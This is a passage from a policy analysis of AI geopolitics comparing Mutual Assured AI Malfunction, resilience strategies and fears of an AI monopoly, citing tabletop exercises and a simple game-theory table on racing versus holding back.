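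MAIM might encourage small attacks. Cold War theorists noticed that when nuclear weapons made a large war too dangerous, smaller conflicts could seem safer. Also, the mildest forms of MAIM are covert cyber attacks, so a state that used them would find it harder to object when others did the same.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could help in one way. A state that feared sabotage might accept inspections or slow down, and its lead might then never become large enough to exploit. But rivals would have to start pressuring that state long before superintelligence, when sabotage would be much harder to justify.

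### Resilience

A target can also prepare to withstand attacks without identifying the attacker or measuring a rival's AI. Mazarr calls this strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Its four parts are restraint and reassurance between the United States and China, better intelligence about AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all a society that can keep working during an attack. The last part would mean protecting infrastructure better, planning for recovery and practicing how to operate with some systems down.

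Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that no rival could expect to gain much from attacking first. The strategy does not try to win the AI race or slow it.

Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM here. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might regard as a serious escalation. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might even leave security weaker so that rivals could see what was happening, although this would also make the models easier to steal.

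Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds the economic argument that a country's gain from AI is its benefit minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year and loses 6 to such incidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later, gains 8 and loses 2. The rival catches up six years after the leader starts, and then pulls ahead. The numbers are invented, and Jackson writes mainly about AI incidents in general, so a deliberate attack by the leader could change the result.

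Resilience is probably the better strategy against the attacks discussed here, since it includes backups, checks by editors and the other defences described earlier. It also protects against criminals, so the money is not wasted if no monopoly ever appears. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercise also wanted backup systems, secure communications and a plan before the crisis began. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated AI-enabled crises that RAND Europe has since run with senior German, Dutch and French officials.

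Resilience does not punish the attacker, who can keep trying, and many systems will take years to secure. It would also offer little protection against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, which is the case that worries supporters of MAIM.

### Fear of a monopoly

Fear that one power will monopolize advanced AI could cause a conflict even if no power ever does. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the belief motivating the race to superintelligence also makes it dangerous. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China has good reason to attack before the United States gets it.

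Exercises provide some evidence that targets may respond aggressively. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator's judgement is weak evidence about China, and TIME notes that the game's rules assume powerful and dangerous AI will come soon.

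Whether states can escape this depends partly on what they stand to gain. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The two sides sabotage each other, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first to the model makes matters worse, while adding risks that both sides share, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls, can make cooperation possible.

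A simple example shows why. Suppose each side can race or hold back, with these payoffs to itself:

| Choices | Without shared risks | With shared risks |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the other holds back | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

Without shared risks, racing is always the better choice. If shared risks lower each racing side's payoff by 1.5, holding back becomes better as long as the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. AI Frontiers calls this a trust dilemma. The outcome then depends on what each side believes about the other, so a false rumour of a secret project could be enough to start a race.

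Neither government seems to feel this fear strongly now. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which adoption matters as much as having the best model. But the fear could grow before any monopoly exists. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps writes that the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before highly capable AI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other.

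Mazarr would reduce the fear by having rivals formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Delaney doubts that promises could bind a leader once it had a decisive advantage, but mentions that the leader's AI could be trained not to help overthrow foreign governments. Rivals would need to verify that the model in use had this restriction. Even then, if the restriction covered only overthrowing governments, the leader could still use its AI to hack, spread propaganda and manipulate markets.
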